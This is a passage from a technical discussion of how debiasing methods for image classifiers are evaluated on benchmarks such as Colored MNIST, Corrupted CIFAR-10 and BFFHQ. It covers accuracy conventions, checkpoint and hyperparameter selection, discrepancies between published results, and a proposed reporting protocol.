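Only part of the drop from 100% to 62% should count as damage, because the ordinary network gets its perfect score from the colour. Without using colour, a network can only do as well on aligned images as its ability to read digits allows. A fairer comparison is the 96.41% that the same kind of network reaches after training on unbiased data. By that standard LfF reads digits poorly, but it ignores colour almost completely (its gap is about −1 point).

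Whether the drop matters in practice depends on how many aligned images the network will meet. If their share is $p$, the accuracy is

$$pA + (1-p)C.$$

With these figures, the ordinary network is more accurate than LfF when $p$ is above about 49%. On data like the training set, where $p$ is 99.5%, it would classify nearly every example correctly, while LfF would classify about 62% correctly.

#### How far to trust the result

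The calculation multiplies one published figure by ten and the other by nine, so rounding them to two decimals can shift the implied aligned accuracy by up to 0.1 points. This accounts for the impossible 100.05.

If both figures come from the same networks, noise between training runs is not a problem, because the formula holds exactly for the averages. If they come from different runs or different stages of training, the errors do not cancel. For LfF, the published spreads are 1.97 and 1.94 points over three runs. If these are standard deviations and the two figures were independent, the implied 62% would have a standard error of about 15 points. The 48.6% for REPAIR is particularly doubtful because Nam and colleagues report the best of four variants, and the best variant on one test set may not be the best on the other.

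When the aligned accuracy stays near 100% in every run, the spread of the unbiased accuracy should be 0.9 times that of the conflicting accuracy. For ordinary training on Colored MNIST, the published spreads fit this ratio almost exactly when 95, 98 or 99% of the training data is bias-aligned. At 99.5%, the conflicting spread is 1.44, so the unbiased spread should be about 1.30, but the published value is 0.13, which a misplaced decimal point would explain.

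The Corrupted CIFAR-10 results are also odd. When 95, 98 or 99% of the training images are aligned, the implied aligned accuracy of ordinary training is between 97 and 99% on both versions, but at 99.5% it drops to about 84%. A stronger bias should not make aligned images harder to classify. An error of about 1.5 points in the conflicting accuracy could produce the drop, so we can probably learn little about the networks from the two values at 99.5%.

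Some published pairs of unbiased and conflicting accuracy cannot describe the same network on the same test set. In an appendix, Nam and colleagues vary the severity of the corruptions, and at the mildest level of the first version of Corrupted CIFAR-10 they report an unbiased accuracy of 35.37% and a conflicting accuracy of 44.23% for ordinary training. Conflicting images make up 90% of the unbiased set, so a network with that conflicting accuracy would score at least 39.8%, even if it got every aligned image wrong. The reported figures imply an aligned accuracy of −44%. They must come from different networks or different test sets, or one of them is a mistake. Checking a results table against the formula takes a minute and is worth doing before drawing conclusions from small differences.

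### A paper that reports all three

Li, Hoogs and Xu (2022), in *Discover and Mitigate Unknown Biases with Debiasing Alternate Networks*, measured the aligned accuracy directly, so their results can confirm what the calculation suggests about LfF. Their own method, DebiAN, alternates between training two networks. A "discoverer" splits each class's images into two groups so that the classifier's confidence differs as much as possible between them. The classifier then trains with extra weight on the group where it does worse.

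They ran ordinary training, LfF and DebiAN on two versions of Colored MNIST, one with coloured digits and one with coloured backgrounds. The figures below are for training sets in which 99.5% of the images are bias-aligned. The last column gives the accuracy recalculated using the weights of a test set with equal-sized groups, which is 10% aligned and 90% conflicting.

| Version and method | Aligned | Conflicting | "Unbiased" as published | With 10/90 weights |
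|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit: ordinary training | 100.00 | 7.92 | 53.96 | 17.1 |
| Digit: LfF | 54.13 | 57.11 | 55.62 | 56.8 |
| Digit: DebiAN | 100.00 | 24.83 | 62.41 | 32.3 |
| Background: ordinary training | 99.97 | 1.98 | 50.98 | 11.8 |
| Background: LfF | 42.98 | 61.37 | 52.17 | 59.5 |
| Background: DebiAN | 100.00 | 20.94 | 60.47 | 28.8 |

LfF does lose accuracy on aligned images. It got 54% of them right when the digit was coloured, somewhat below the 62% implied by Nam and colleagues' figures. Some difference is unsurprising, because Li and colleagues could not reproduce the published scores using the official LfF code. On coloured backgrounds the aligned accuracy was 43%, about 18 points below the conflicting accuracy. There the network still used the colour, but it had partly learned to treat a matching colour as evidence against the right digit. Li and colleagues attribute the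 loss to LfF weighting the conflicting images too heavily.

DebiAN kept its perfect aligned accuracy, but its gaps of 75 and 79 points show that it still depended mostly on colour. Which method is more accurate depends on the mix of test images. On coloured digits, LfF is more accurate when fewer than about 41% of the images are aligned, and DebiAN is above that.

### Different test sets with the same name

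Li and colleagues report "unbiased" accuracy as the plain mean of the aligned and conflicting accuracies. For ten classes, this differs from the unbiased accuracy that Nam and colleagues defined, which gives the aligned accuracy 10% of the weight and the conflicting accuracy 90%. The choice reverses the ranking on coloured digits, where DebiAN beats LfF by about 7 points with equal weights but LfF beats DebiAN by about 24 with 10/90 weights. Equal weights would also change Nam and colleagues' own results. Group DRO would come first with 70.1%, and ordinary training would score 64.1%, slightly ahead of LfF at 63.0%.

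Li and colleagues print LfF's published 63.39% in the same table as their own averages. Their ordinary network got only 7.92% of the conflicting images right, against 28.15% for Nam and colleagues' ordinary network. A reader who compares the columns directly will also wrongly conclude that Li and colleagues' network was much less biased, because it averaged 53.96% against 35.34%.

Both averages are legitimate. The half-and-half version measures how a network would do if the colour matched the digit in half of all cases, which is still a strong correlation for ten digits. A network that uses only colour scores 50% on such a test set, rather than 10%, which helps tell the conventions apart in a ten-class paper. If a heavily biased ordinary network scores near 50% "unbiased", the test set is probably half aligned. If it scores between 10 and 35%, the groups are probably equal in size.

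With two bias attributes, the conventions give results that differ more. Li and colleagues, who introduced Multi-Color MNIST, report four accuracies on it, one for each combination of alignment or conflict with the left and right colours, and average them. In their main experiment, ordinary training scored 100% on images aligned with both colours, 97.1% on those conflicting only with the right, 27.5% on those conflicting only with the left, and 5.2% on those conflicting with both. The plain average is 57.4%. If both colours were independent of the digit, the weights would be 1, 9, 9 and 81%, and the average would be 16.4%. With the same weights, DebiAN's published 72.0% would become 29.4%.

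In *Signal Is Harder to Learn than Bias*, Vandenhirtz, Manduchi and colleagues (2023) follow Nam and colleagues in using a test set where the target and the bias attribute are independent and uniformly distributed. Even so, their ordinary network got 43.70% on Colored MNIST with 0.5% conflicting images, about eight points more than in the two earlier papers. They attribute such differences to generating a new dataset for each run instead of changing only the network's initial weights. This can shift the average if the earlier papers happened to use an unusually hard set of colours. However, it should also widen the spread between runs, and theirs is only 0.83 points, against 3.49 in Lee and colleagues' experiment, so other differences in training probably contribute.

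### Two classes and the case of BFFHQ

For Colored MNIST and Corrupted CIFAR-10, Lee and colleagues report accuracy on an unbiased test set, but for BFFHQ they use only the conflicting images, young men and old women. They leave out the aligned images because these would make up half of an unbiased two-class set, and a network that uses only gender would still classify them correctly, inflating the score.

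Ordinary training scored 56.87% on the conflicting faces and DFA 63.87%, a difference of 7 points. If both networks got every aligned face right, their unbiased accuracies would be 78.4% and 81.9%, which look high and differ by only 3.5 points. With ten classes, using unbiased accuracy instead of conflicting accuracy would shrink the difference by only a tenth. For two classes, then, conflicting accuracy is the more sensitive measure of whether the shortcut has weakened.

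Bias-conflicting accuracy alone has a serious weakness when there are only two classes. Suppose a network learns the gender rule backwards and calls every man young and every woman old. It gets all the conflicting faces right and all the aligned faces wrong, so it scores 100% on the BFFHQ test without using age. Its unbiased accuracy of 50% would reveal the problem. With ten digits, a network that only avoids the digit matching the bias reaches 11.1% on conflicting images, so this trick cannot produce a good score.

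A debiasing method could move a network in this direction by giving conflicting images too much weight. If each of BFFHQ's 96 conflicting training photographs has more than 199 times the weight of an aligned one, together they outweigh the aligned ones, and the weighted data link women with old age. The published BFFHQ accuracies are well below 100% and don't suggest that any method has gone that far. But a partial reversal would also raise the conflicting accuracy, and readers can't distinguish it from better recognition of age if a table reports only that accuracy. LfF's 43% accuracy on aligned digits with coloured backgrounds shows that a partial reversal can happen even with ten classes.

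Reporting the aligned accuracy next to the conflicting one fixes this. It requires some held-out photographs of young women and old men, but no extra training.

Descriptions of test sets are also unreliable. Wang and colleagues describe their test sets for BFFHQ, BAR and a dogs-and-cats dataset as unbiased, but their BFFHQ test set probably contains only conflicting faces. Ordinary training scores 53.27% on it at the 0.5% setting, close to the accuracies on conflicting faces that Lee and colleagues measured (56.87%) and Li and colleagues list (51.03%). If half the test faces were aligned and the network got nearly all of them right, its conflicting accuracy would have to be about 7%, far below either figure.

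### Worst-group accuracy

Conflicting accuracy is an average, so it may not reveal a group on which the network almost always fails. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy in any group. To illustrate the difference, consider an invented example with three digits and three colours, in which most training images of 1 are red, most of 4 are green and most of 7 are blue. The table gives the accuracy in each of the nine digit-colour groups.

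| Digit | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **98** | 85 | 80 |
| 4 | 75 | **96** | 70 |
| 7 | 72 | 18 | **97** |

The aligned groups, in bold, average 97% accuracy. The six conflicting groups average 66.7%, and the unbiased accuracy is 76.8%. The green 7s have the lowest accuracy, at 18%, presumably because the network classifies most of them as 4s.

Now suppose another network has the same aligned accuracies, but its accuracies on the six conflicting groups are 66, 68, 65, 69, 64 and 68%. Its aligned, conflicting and unbiased accuracies match the first network's, but its worst-group accuracy is 64% instead of 18%, which makes a large difference to someone who has to rely on the classifier for green 7s.

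Worst-group accuracy can never be higher than the aligned or conflicting accuracy, because each of those is an average over groups and the lowest group cannot be above the average. This makes it sensitive to overcorrection. On coloured backgrounds, LfF got 61% of conflicting images right but only 43% of aligned images, so at least one of the ten aligned groups had an accuracy of 43% or lower. A network that applied a reversed gender rule on BFFHQ would have a worst-group accuracy of zero.

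The measure works well on CelebA's four groups of hair colour and gender, for which Li and colleagues report both average and worst-group accuracy. DebiAN raised the average from 79.8% to 84.0% and the worst-group accuracy from 37.9% to 52.9%. Even with DebiAN, the classifier was wrong on nearly half the images in the worst group, which is hard to guess from an average of 84%.

With ten classes, worst-group accuracy is much noisier, because each of the 100 groups has only about 100 test images. Suppose a network's true accuracy is 60% in all 90 conflicting groups. By chance alone, each group's measured accuracy varies with a standard deviation of about 5 points, and the lowest of the 90 would typically be near 48%, which is 12 points below the true accuracy of every group. With a new set of test images, a different group would probably have the lowest accuracy. Using more test images per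 group reduces the problem, and so does averaging each group's accuracy over several training runs before taking the lowest.

When a paper reports the full grid of test accuracies and the number of images in each group, readers can calculate any of these measures, including an average with weights that suit their own data.

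## Choosing checkpoints, hyperparameters and baselines

A network's weights change with every batch of training images, and researchers usually save a copy of them, called a checkpoint, after each epoch (one full pass through the training data). On Colored MNIST, Nam and colleagues trained for 100 epochs, and Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *SelecMix*, trained for 200. Aligned and conflicting accuracy vary between checkpoints, and on a biased dataset the conflicting accuracy of two checkpoints from one run can differ by tens of points. A published score therefore depends on which checkpoint the researchers report. It also depends on how they chose the hyperparameters, which are settings fixed before training, such as the learning rate.

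### Four ways to pick a checkpoint

| Rule | What you must know about the bias | How the score errs |
|---|---|---|
| Last epoch | Nothing | Too low if the network gets worse late in training |
| Best epoch on the test set | Which test images conflict, or how to balance them | Too high |
| Best epoch on validation images with the training bias | Nothing | Too low for debiasing methods |
| Best epoch on balanced validation images | The bias attribute, and a supply of conflicting images | Fair for the benchmark, too high for someone who doesn't know the bias |

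Reporting last-epoch accuracy is safe only if the researchers fix the number of epochs before they see any test results. Someone who tries 50, 100 and 200 epochs and keeps the one with the highest test score has used the test set to choose the training length.

Many papers openly select on the test set. Hwang and colleagues report the best test accuracy, which they call "oracle" selection, because most of these benchmarks lack an unbiased validation set. They say earlier papers, including those on LfF and DFA, did the same, although neither of those two states a selection rule.

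The best of many noisy accuracy measurements usually overstates a network's typical accuracy. Suppose a network's bias-conflicting accuracy fluctuates around 60% from epoch to epoch, with no trend. If the epochs were independent, the best of 100 would average about 67.5% with a standard deviation of 3 points, and about 62.5% with a standard deviation of 1 point. Neighbouring epochs resemble each other, so the real gain is smaller, but it still grows with the size of the fluctuations. Reporting the best epoch therefore favours methods whose accuracy fluctuates more.

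A validation set with the training bias is easy to get by holding out part of the training set, and *BiasEdit* holds out a random 20%. If a share $p$ of these images is aligned, the validation accuracy is again $pA + (1-p)C$. At $p = 0.995$, one point of aligned accuracy counts as much as 199 points of conflicting accuracy, so a checkpoint that has started to ignore colour will nearly always score lower than one that relies on it. The held-out set also contains very few conflicting images. A fifth of Lee and colleagues' Colored MNIST at the 0.5% setting has about 50, leaving about 200 for training.

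A balanced validation set avoids these problems, and for coloured digits it takes almost no work to make. Lee and colleagues did not train on 5,000 of MNIST's training images. Anyone using their dataset could colour these at random to get about 4,500 conflicting validation images without changing the training or test set.

Choosing checkpoints on this balanced validation set has a problem: at the 0.5% setting, it would contain 18 times as many bias-conflicting images as the training set, and in practice someone who had those images would train on them. A selling point of LfF, DFA and SelecMix is also that they need no bias labels, but choosing a checkpoint on balanced images relies on knowledge of the bias. Choosing on a balanced set shows what a method can learn from the biased data when someone picks the checkpoint well, while choosing on a biased set gives a result closer to what a user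 would get without knowing that the bias exists.

### How much the rule changes the scores

*BiasEdit* applies two rules to the same nine methods. Its own method uses a vision-language model to list keywords for each training image, finds the keyword most informative about each class, and uses an image editor to change the feature that keyword describes, for example by turning a young woman into a young man. The classifier then trains on both the original and edited images. The other methods include LfF, DFA and SelecMix, which blends pairs of training images that seem to share a class but not a bias value, or a bias value but not a class.

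The table gives results for Colored MNIST with 1% bias-conflicting images. One pair of columns is for the checkpoint that did best on validation images with the same bias as the training set, and the other is for the checkpoint with the highest bias-conflicting accuracy on the test set.

| Method | Biased validation: aligned | Biased validation: conflicting | Best conflicting: aligned | Best conflicting: conflicting |
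|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 99.78 | 37.84 | 99.83 | 40.56 |
| LfF | 94.67 | 50.44 | 82.27 | 71.04 |
| DFA | 97.10 | 25.17 | 88.54 | 72.48 |
| SelecMix | 97.21 | 73.54 | 93.24 | 78.85 |
| BiasEdit | 96.42 | 92.73 | 96.42 | 93.52 |

DFA's bias-conflicting accuracy differs by 47 points between the two checkpoint-selection rules. It is about 13 points worse than ordinary training when the checkpoint is selected on biased validation data, and 32 points better when the checkpoint with the highest conflicting accuracy is used. The choice of rule could therefore change the conclusion about whether DFA works.

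On a validation set with 99% aligned images, the DFA checkpoint that misclassifies most conflicting digits would score about 96.4% and the much less biased one about 88.4%, so biased validation accuracy favors the first. DFA starts to swap features only after 10,000 training steps, so this rule may also have picked checkpoints from before then. The choice of rule matters much less when conflicting images are more common. With 5% conflicting images, DFA's accuracy on them was 85.71% and 87.25% under the two rules.

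With two classes, choosing by conflicting accuracy can select a bad model, because a network can raise that accuracy by associating each value of the bias attribute with the opposite class. The next table shows results on Dogs & Cats, where the bias attribute is fur colour, and Waterbirds, where it is the background. Neither training set contained conflicting images. Each entry lists aligned accuracy, conflicting accuracy and their mean, which for two classes equals the unbiased accuracy.

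| Dataset and method | Biased validation | Best conflicting checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs & Cats: ordinary training | 97.32 / 20.03 / 58.67 | 93.51 / 25.83 / 59.67 |
| Dogs & Cats: LfF | 83.45 / 30.35 / 56.90 | 59.75 / 54.43 / 57.09 |
| Dogs & Cats: SelecMix | 72.30 / 32.38 / 52.34 | 29.03 / 80.98 / 55.00 |
| Dogs & Cats: BiasEdit | 96.91 / 59.04 / 77.98 | 94.37 / 69.04 / 81.71 |
| Waterbirds: ordinary training | 95.09 / 21.74 / 58.42 | 93.66 / 34.17 / 63.92 |
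| Waterbirds: LfF | 83.47 / 39.91 / 61.69 | 63.64 / 71.58 / 67.61 |
| Waterbirds: SelecMix | 84.22 / 54.66 / 69.44 | 27.94 / 83.71 / 55.83 |
| Waterbirds: BiasEdit | 91.49 / 58.28 / 74.88 | 83.07 / 69.03 / 76.05 |

SelecMix has the highest conflicting accuracy of all nine methods on both datasets, 80.98% and 83.71%. At the same checkpoints, it classifies fewer than 30% of the aligned images correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. So the network still uses fur colour or background, but mostly to predict the opposite class from the one they accompany in aligned images. Its means of aligned and conflicting accuracy are 55.00% and 55.83%, while a classifier that ignored the species would have a mean of 50%. On Waterbirds, SelecMix's mean is the second highest of the nine under biased validation and the lowest at the checkpoint with the best conflicting accuracy.

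These conditions are harsher than those SelecMix was designed for, since Hwang and colleagues tested it with at least 0.5% conflicting images. But the same trade-off appears on BFFHQ's faces at a 5% ratio. There SelecMix's best accuracy on the conflicting faces (young men and old women) was 82.92%, with 61.31% on the aligned faces, while ordinary training reached 80.84% and 98.73%. SelecMix's gain of about two points on conflicting faces therefore came with a loss of about 37 points on aligned ones.

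Choosing by conflicting accuracy doesn't always lower aligned accuracy much. On BFFHQ with no conflicting images, DeNetDM, which uses networks of different depths, gained about 14 points of conflicting accuracy from this rule and lost less than one point of aligned accuracy. Readers can tell whether the loss is large or small only if the paper reports aligned accuracy at the same checkpoint.

The *BiasEdit* team stands to benefit from changing the convention, because its method would rank only fifth on Waterbirds by best conflicting accuracy. The aligned accuracies still justify the complaint, and the method has the highest mean under both rules on all four datasets. However, if its validation images came from the edited training set, its validation set was less biased than its competitors'. The paper recommends validating on edited images when the real ones are biased.

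### Tuning the hyperparameters

Choosing hyperparameters poses the same problem as choosing checkpoints, but with many more candidates. If researchers try 30 settings and save 200 checkpoints for each, they are choosing among 6,000 networks. Hwang and colleagues tried 30 settings for one competitor, Just Train Twice (JTT), which trains an ordinary network and then a second one that sees the first network's mistakes more often. They used the default settings for other competitors, though they noted that the best values might vary with the conflicting ratio. Similarly, they kept their own method's main settings fixed across datasets and ratios.

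Lee and colleagues changed DFA's settings with the ratio of bias-conflicting samples in the training set. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, they used one set of loss weights at 1% and 2% and another at 0.5% and 5%, and they halved the learning rate at 0.5%. They do not explain how they chose these values. A user with a new dataset and an unknown ratio would not know which settings to use.

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan studied how much the validation data affect such choices in *Are Bias Mitigation Techniques for Deep Learning Effective?* (2021). They scored candidate models on CelebA with a weighted average of the group accuracies, and varied the weights with a parameter $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 0$ every group counts equally. Higher values favour the groups that are common in training, and at $\alpha = -1$ the training bias is inverted. One weighting that behaves this way is

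$$\mathrm{Acc}(\alpha) = \frac{\sum_g n_g^{\alpha}\,\mathrm{acc}_g}{\sum_g n_g^{\alpha}},$$

where $n_g$ is the number of training images in group $g$ and $\mathrm{acc}_g$ is the accuracy on that group. If one group is 50 times as large as another, it gets 50 times the weight at $\alpha = 1$, 2,500 times at $\alpha = 2$ and a fiftieth at $\alpha = -1$.

They varied $\alpha$ from $-1$ to 2 and recorded how the test accuracy of the selected models changed. Accuracy on the rare group, blond men, varied most for three methods: upweighting rare groups, Group DRO, and RUBi, which uses a biased model to mask another model's predictions. Comparing these methods at a single $\alpha$ is therefore a poor guide to how they would compare at another.

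Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan argue that a good method should produce robust models whatever the tuning distribution. This is sensible, because the people who use a method rarely know what mix of cases it will meet. But accuracy on the rare group has to be high as well as stable, since a classifier that got almost every blond man wrong at every $\alpha$ would also be stable.

Giving every method the same default settings does not make a comparison neutral either, since a default learning rate may suit one method and make another perform badly. *Different Horses for Different Courses* (2024) tests seven methods for reducing unfair bias on seven tabular datasets, varying the batch size, learning rate and network architecture as well as the random seed. The paper argues that a single standard setting hides trends that appear when these change. It studies fairness rather than planted shortcuts, but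 the same difficulty arises in both.

### One setting, several published scores

Three papers ran LfF on Colored MNIST with the same nominal ratios. The table gives their accuracies on an unbiased test set.

| Paper | 0.5%: ordinary | 0.5%: LfF | 0.5%: DFA | 5%: ordinary | 5%: LfF | 5%: DFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nam and colleagues, 2020 | 35.34 | 63.39 | – | 77.63 | 85.39 | – |
| Lee and colleagues, 2021 | 35.19 | 52.50 | 65.22 | 82.17 | 80.57 | 89.66 |
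| Hwang and colleagues, 2022 | 35.71 | 63.86 | 67.37 | 82.12 | 89.42 | 89.86 |

When 0.5% of training examples are bias-conflicting, LfF scores 11 points lower in Lee and colleagues' paper than in the original LfF paper. At 5%, LfF scores about 8 points higher than ordinary training in the original paper but 1.6 points lower in Lee and colleagues' paper. That 1.6-point deficit is not firm evidence that LfF is worse, because its three runs had a standard deviation of 3.84 points, which gives the difference a standard error of about 2.3. The 11-point gap at 0.5% is about six standard errors, so variation between random seeds cannot explain it.

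DFA's apparent improvement over LfF differs between papers. Lee and colleagues report a lead of nearly 13 points at 0.5% and 9 at 5%, while Hwang and colleagues report 3.5 and 0.4. DFA's own scores are much the same in both papers, so nearly all of the difference comes from LfF's scores.

The datasets cannot explain the 52.50% result, as long as the files that Lee and colleagues released are the ones behind the published figures. Their version has different colours and fewer images, including fewer conflicting ones. But Hwang and colleagues used the released datasets, and their LfF scored 63.86%, almost the same as in the original paper.

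Differences in training settings could also explain the gap. On Colored MNIST, Nam and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.001, Lee and colleagues used 0.01, and Hwang and colleagues used 0.005. Results on other datasets don't settle whether this caused the gap. On Corrupted CIFAR-10 at 0.5%, the two later papers used different rates, 0.0005 and 0.001, but their LfF scores of 28.57% and 29.36% agree within noise. On BFFHQ, both used 0.0001, but their LfF scores were 62.2% and 65.60%. The papers may also differ in training length and learning rate decay.

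The selection rule could also produce a gap of this size. *BiasEdit* uses Lee and colleagues' learning rate of 0.01 on the same kind of dataset. When its LfF results at the 1% ratio are weighted to match an unbiased test set (10% aligned and 90% conflicting images), choosing the checkpoint by biased validation gives 54.9%, and choosing the one with the best conflicting accuracy gives 72.2%. Lee and colleagues' 61.89% at that ratio falls between the two. Neither the LfF paper nor the DFA paper states its selection rule, so readers cannot separate the effect of the rule from that of the learning rate. Running LfF on the released data at all three learning rates and recording the test accuracy after every epoch could settle this with little compute.

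Even the accuracy of ordinary training varies between papers. With 5% bias-conflicting samples, it was 77.63% for Nam and colleagues and about 82% in both later papers. Against the higher baseline, the original LfF result of 85.39% would be a gain of about 3 points instead of 8. This comparison mixes datasets, but it shows how much a claimed gain can depend on the effort put into the baseline.

#### Two values for one method

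Reported results can also differ within one paper. Lee and colleagues report DFA's accuracy on Corrupted CIFAR-10 at 1% as 36.49% in their main results and 52.31% in an ablation study, which measures a method with parts removed. Both figures seem to describe the complete method in the same setting. The ablation's figures for the complete method on Colored MNIST and BFFHQ match the main results exactly.

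The lower value is more likely to be right. Hwang and colleagues' own run of DFA at that ratio scored 33.80%. The main results also rise steadily with the ratio, from 29.95% at 0.5% to 51.13% at 5%. A score of 52.31% at 1% would break that pattern. The 52.31% might come from another setting, but nothing in the paper confirms this.

The choice changes how much delaying feature swapping appears to help DFA. In the ablation without the delay, DFA scored 32.81%. The delay adds almost 20 points on this dataset if the complete method scores 52.31%, but less than 4 if it scores 36.49%.

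### A protocol for reporting

The following procedure avoids most of these problems, at the cost of some extra computing.

1. State the selection rule and the maximum number of epochs before training. For a planted bias, the best checkpoint on a balanced validation set is a good main rule. If a method claims to need no knowledge of the bias, report the result under biased validation as well.

2. Keep the test images out of every choice. If there is no separate supply of conflicting images, as may be the case for face photographs, split the test set in half at random. Use one half for selection and the other for the reported scores, and publish the list of files in each.

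3. Tune ordinary training and every competing method with the same number of trials as the new method. Use the same images for selection throughout. If you quote a published baseline, print your own run of it alongside.

4. Once the settings are fixed, train again with new random seeds, and report the mean and standard deviation. Three runs are often too few. If runs vary by 3 points, it takes about eight runs per method before a 3-point difference reaches two standard errors.

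5. Report aligned, conflicting and unbiased accuracy from the same checkpoint. Choosing the best epoch separately for each column produces three numbers that no single network achieved. Say whether "unbiased" means equal groups or the plain mean of the other two accuracies.

6. Publish the three accuracies for every epoch of every run. The file is small, and with it readers can apply whichever selection rule they prefer.

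## How scores change with the conflicting ratio and the ease of the cue

Even with a fixed rule for choosing checkpoints, a method's score depends on the share of training images that contradict the planted cue and on how easily a network can learn that cue. Most papers vary the share but keep the cue fixed.

### Four ratios on two datasets

In 2021, Lee and colleagues ran six methods at four conflicting ratios on Colored MNIST and Corrupted CIFAR-10. The table gives the accuracy of four of the methods on an unbiased test set, averaged over three runs. ReBias, which Bahng and colleagues proposed alongside Biased MNIST, trains a helper network that processes only small patches of an image, so the helper relies on colour and texture. It then pushes the main network towards features that are statistically independent of the helper's.

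| Dataset and ratio | Ordinary | ReBias | LfF | DFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, 0.5% | 35.19 | 70.47 | 52.50 | 65.22 |
| Colored MNIST, 1% | 52.09 | 87.40 | 61.89 | 81.73 |
| Colored MNIST, 2% | 65.86 | 92.91 | 71.03 | 84.79 |
| Colored MNIST, 5% | 82.17 | 96.96 | 80.57 | 89.66 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, 0.5% | 23.08 | 22.27 | 28.57 | 29.95 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, 1% | 25.82 | 25.72 | 33.07 | 36.49 |
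| Corrupted CIFAR-10, 2% | 30.06 | 31.66 | 39.91 | 41.78 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, 5% | 39.42 | 43.43 | 50.27 | 51.13 |

On Colored MNIST, DFA beat ordinary training by 30 points at the 0.5% ratio but only by 7.5 points at 5%. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, its lead grew from 7 points to nearly 12 over the same range. DFA would therefore seem to help mostly with digits in a test run only at 0.5%, but more with photographs in one run only at 5%.

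ReBias depends even more on the dataset. It was the best method on Colored MNIST at every ratio, 5 to 8 points ahead of DFA. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, it was a little below ordinary training at 0.5% and only 4 points above it at 5%. This may be because a small patch of a coloured digit shows the colour but rarely the digit, so the main network loses little by ignoring what the helper learns, whereas a small patch of a photograph may contain fur or feathers, which help to identify the animal. Lee and colleagues did not test this explanation.

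Knowing the bias in advance did not guarantee a gain either. EnD, which uses the colour or corruption labels during training, stayed within 3 points of ordinary training at all eight settings. HEX, which removes texture, improved only from 14% to 16% on Corrupted CIFAR-10 with ten times as many conflicting images.

### Why the gain rises and then falls

A method that finds and upweights conflicting images cannot gain anything if the training set has none. There is also nothing to gain when 90% of the images in a ten-class dataset are conflicting, because colour and digit are then independent and ordinary training has no shortcut to learn. The gain from debiasing must therefore peak somewhere between these two ratios, and the usual range of 0.5 to 5% covers only a small part of that interval.

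The next table gives the gain over ordinary training in percentage points. The DFA rows come from Lee and colleagues, and the LfF rows from the 2020 experiments by Nam and colleagues, who used their own versions of the datasets.

| Method and dataset | 0.5% | 1% | 2% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFA, Colored MNIST | 30.0 | 29.6 | 18.9 | 7.5 |
| LfF, Colored MNIST | 28.1 | 23.7 | 18.2 | 7.8 |
| DFA, Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 6.9 | 10.7 | 11.7 | 11.7 |
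| LfF, Corrupted CIFAR-10¹ | 13.7 | 18.7 | 19.2 | 14.7 |
| LfF, Corrupted CIFAR-10² | 16.7 | 20.6 | 20.5 | 17.3 |

On Colored MNIST, the gain is falling or about to fall at the lowest conflicting ratio. It peaks at 1 or 2% on Nam and colleagues' two photograph datasets, and is still levelling off at 5% on Lee and colleagues' version. These patterns are consistent with a single curve that peaks at a lower ratio for digits, probably because a network needs fewer examples to learn a digit's shape than to learn what a frog looks like.

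DFA's gain in points on Colored MNIST shrinks at higher ratios mostly because ordinary training leaves less room for improvement, so the smaller gain doesn't show that DFA works less well. If the ceiling is roughly 96.41%, the accuracy Nam and colleagues' network reached after unbiased training, DFA closed 49% of the distance between ordinary training and the ceiling at a conflicting ratio of 0.5%, 67% at 1%, 62% at 2% and 53% at 5%. The ceiling is only approximate, since ReBias scored slightly above it at 5%. For Corrupted CIFAR-10, a ceiling of 80%, borrowed from Nam and colleagues' two versions, implies that DFA closed about 12% of the distance at 0.5% and 29% at 5%.

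### Results from 2026

De Moura Matos and colleagues tested their method, which switches off units, on Corrupted CIFAR-10 at the same four ratios. A second version also fine-tunes the remaining weights on the same biased images, using the group weights described earlier.

| Method | 0.5% | 1% | 2% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, 2021 | 23.08 | 25.82 | 30.06 | 39.42 |
| Ordinary training, 2026 | 22.03 | 26.89 | 33.42 | 47.18 |
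| DFA, 2021 | 29.95 | 36.49 | 41.78 | 51.13 |
| Units switched off | 21.94 | 23.14 | 42.80 | 55.38 |
| Units switched off, then fine-tuned | 34.18 | 42.44 | 50.53 | 57.22 |

Switching off units raised accuracy by 8 or 9 points at 2% and 5% but not at the two lower ratios. This makes sense because the method can only keep features that the original network has already learned, so it can't help if that network learned little about the objects. The results at 1% had a standard deviation of 11.42 over three runs. Two runs near 30% and one at chance would give about the same mean and spread.

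With fine-tuning, the gain over the 2026 baseline was 12, 16, 17 and 10 points, again rising and then falling. The lead over DFA is harder to interpret. De Moura Matos and colleagues started from a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, while Lee and colleagues mention no pretraining. Pretraining may be why ordinary training at 5% scored almost 8 points higher in 2026. The new method also uses bias labels, unlike DFA.

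They also tested on Biased MNIST, with conflicting ratios as low as 0.3%. The table lists some of their results, including those for BCon+BBal, which combines contrastive learning with a balanced loss.

| Method | 1% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 88.9 | 75.1 | 66.1 |
| ReBias | 88.4 | 75.4 | 65.8 |
| RUBi | 93.6 | 43.0 | 90.4 |
| LfF | 95.1 | 90.3 | 63.7 |
| EnD | 96.0 | 93.9 | 83.7 |
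| BCon+BBal | 98.1 | 97.7 | 97.3 |
| Units switched off, then fine-tuned | 98.1 | 96.3 | 95.9 |

LfF was 15 points better than ordinary training at a conflicting ratio of 0.5% and 2 points worse at 0.3%. In a training set of 60,000 images, lowering the ratio from 0.5% to 0.3% reduces the number of conflicting images from 300 to 180, which is two for each conflicting combination of digit and colour.

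ReBias is the clear winner on Colored MNIST but only level with ordinary training on Biased MNIST, even though both datasets link colours to digits. EnD, by contrast, made almost no difference on Colored MNIST but gained 19 points on Biased MNIST at 0.5%. The scores of the competing methods have no standard deviations, which suggests that they come from earlier papers, so their distance from this baseline is only a rough measure of the gain. RUBi scores 43.0% at 0.5%, about 50 points below its scores at the ratios on either side. A failed run or a misprint seems a more likely cause of that dip than a real effect of the ratio.

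#### No conflicting images at all

At a conflicting ratio of 0% on Colored MNIST, all seven existing debiasing methods in *BiasEdit* did about as badly as ordinary training, with bias-conflicting accuracies between 0.01% and 2.88% under biased validation. The paper's own method reached 91.28%, but the training set did not contain the knowledge needed to tell a digit from its colour, so that knowledge came from the method's pretrained image editor and vision-language model.

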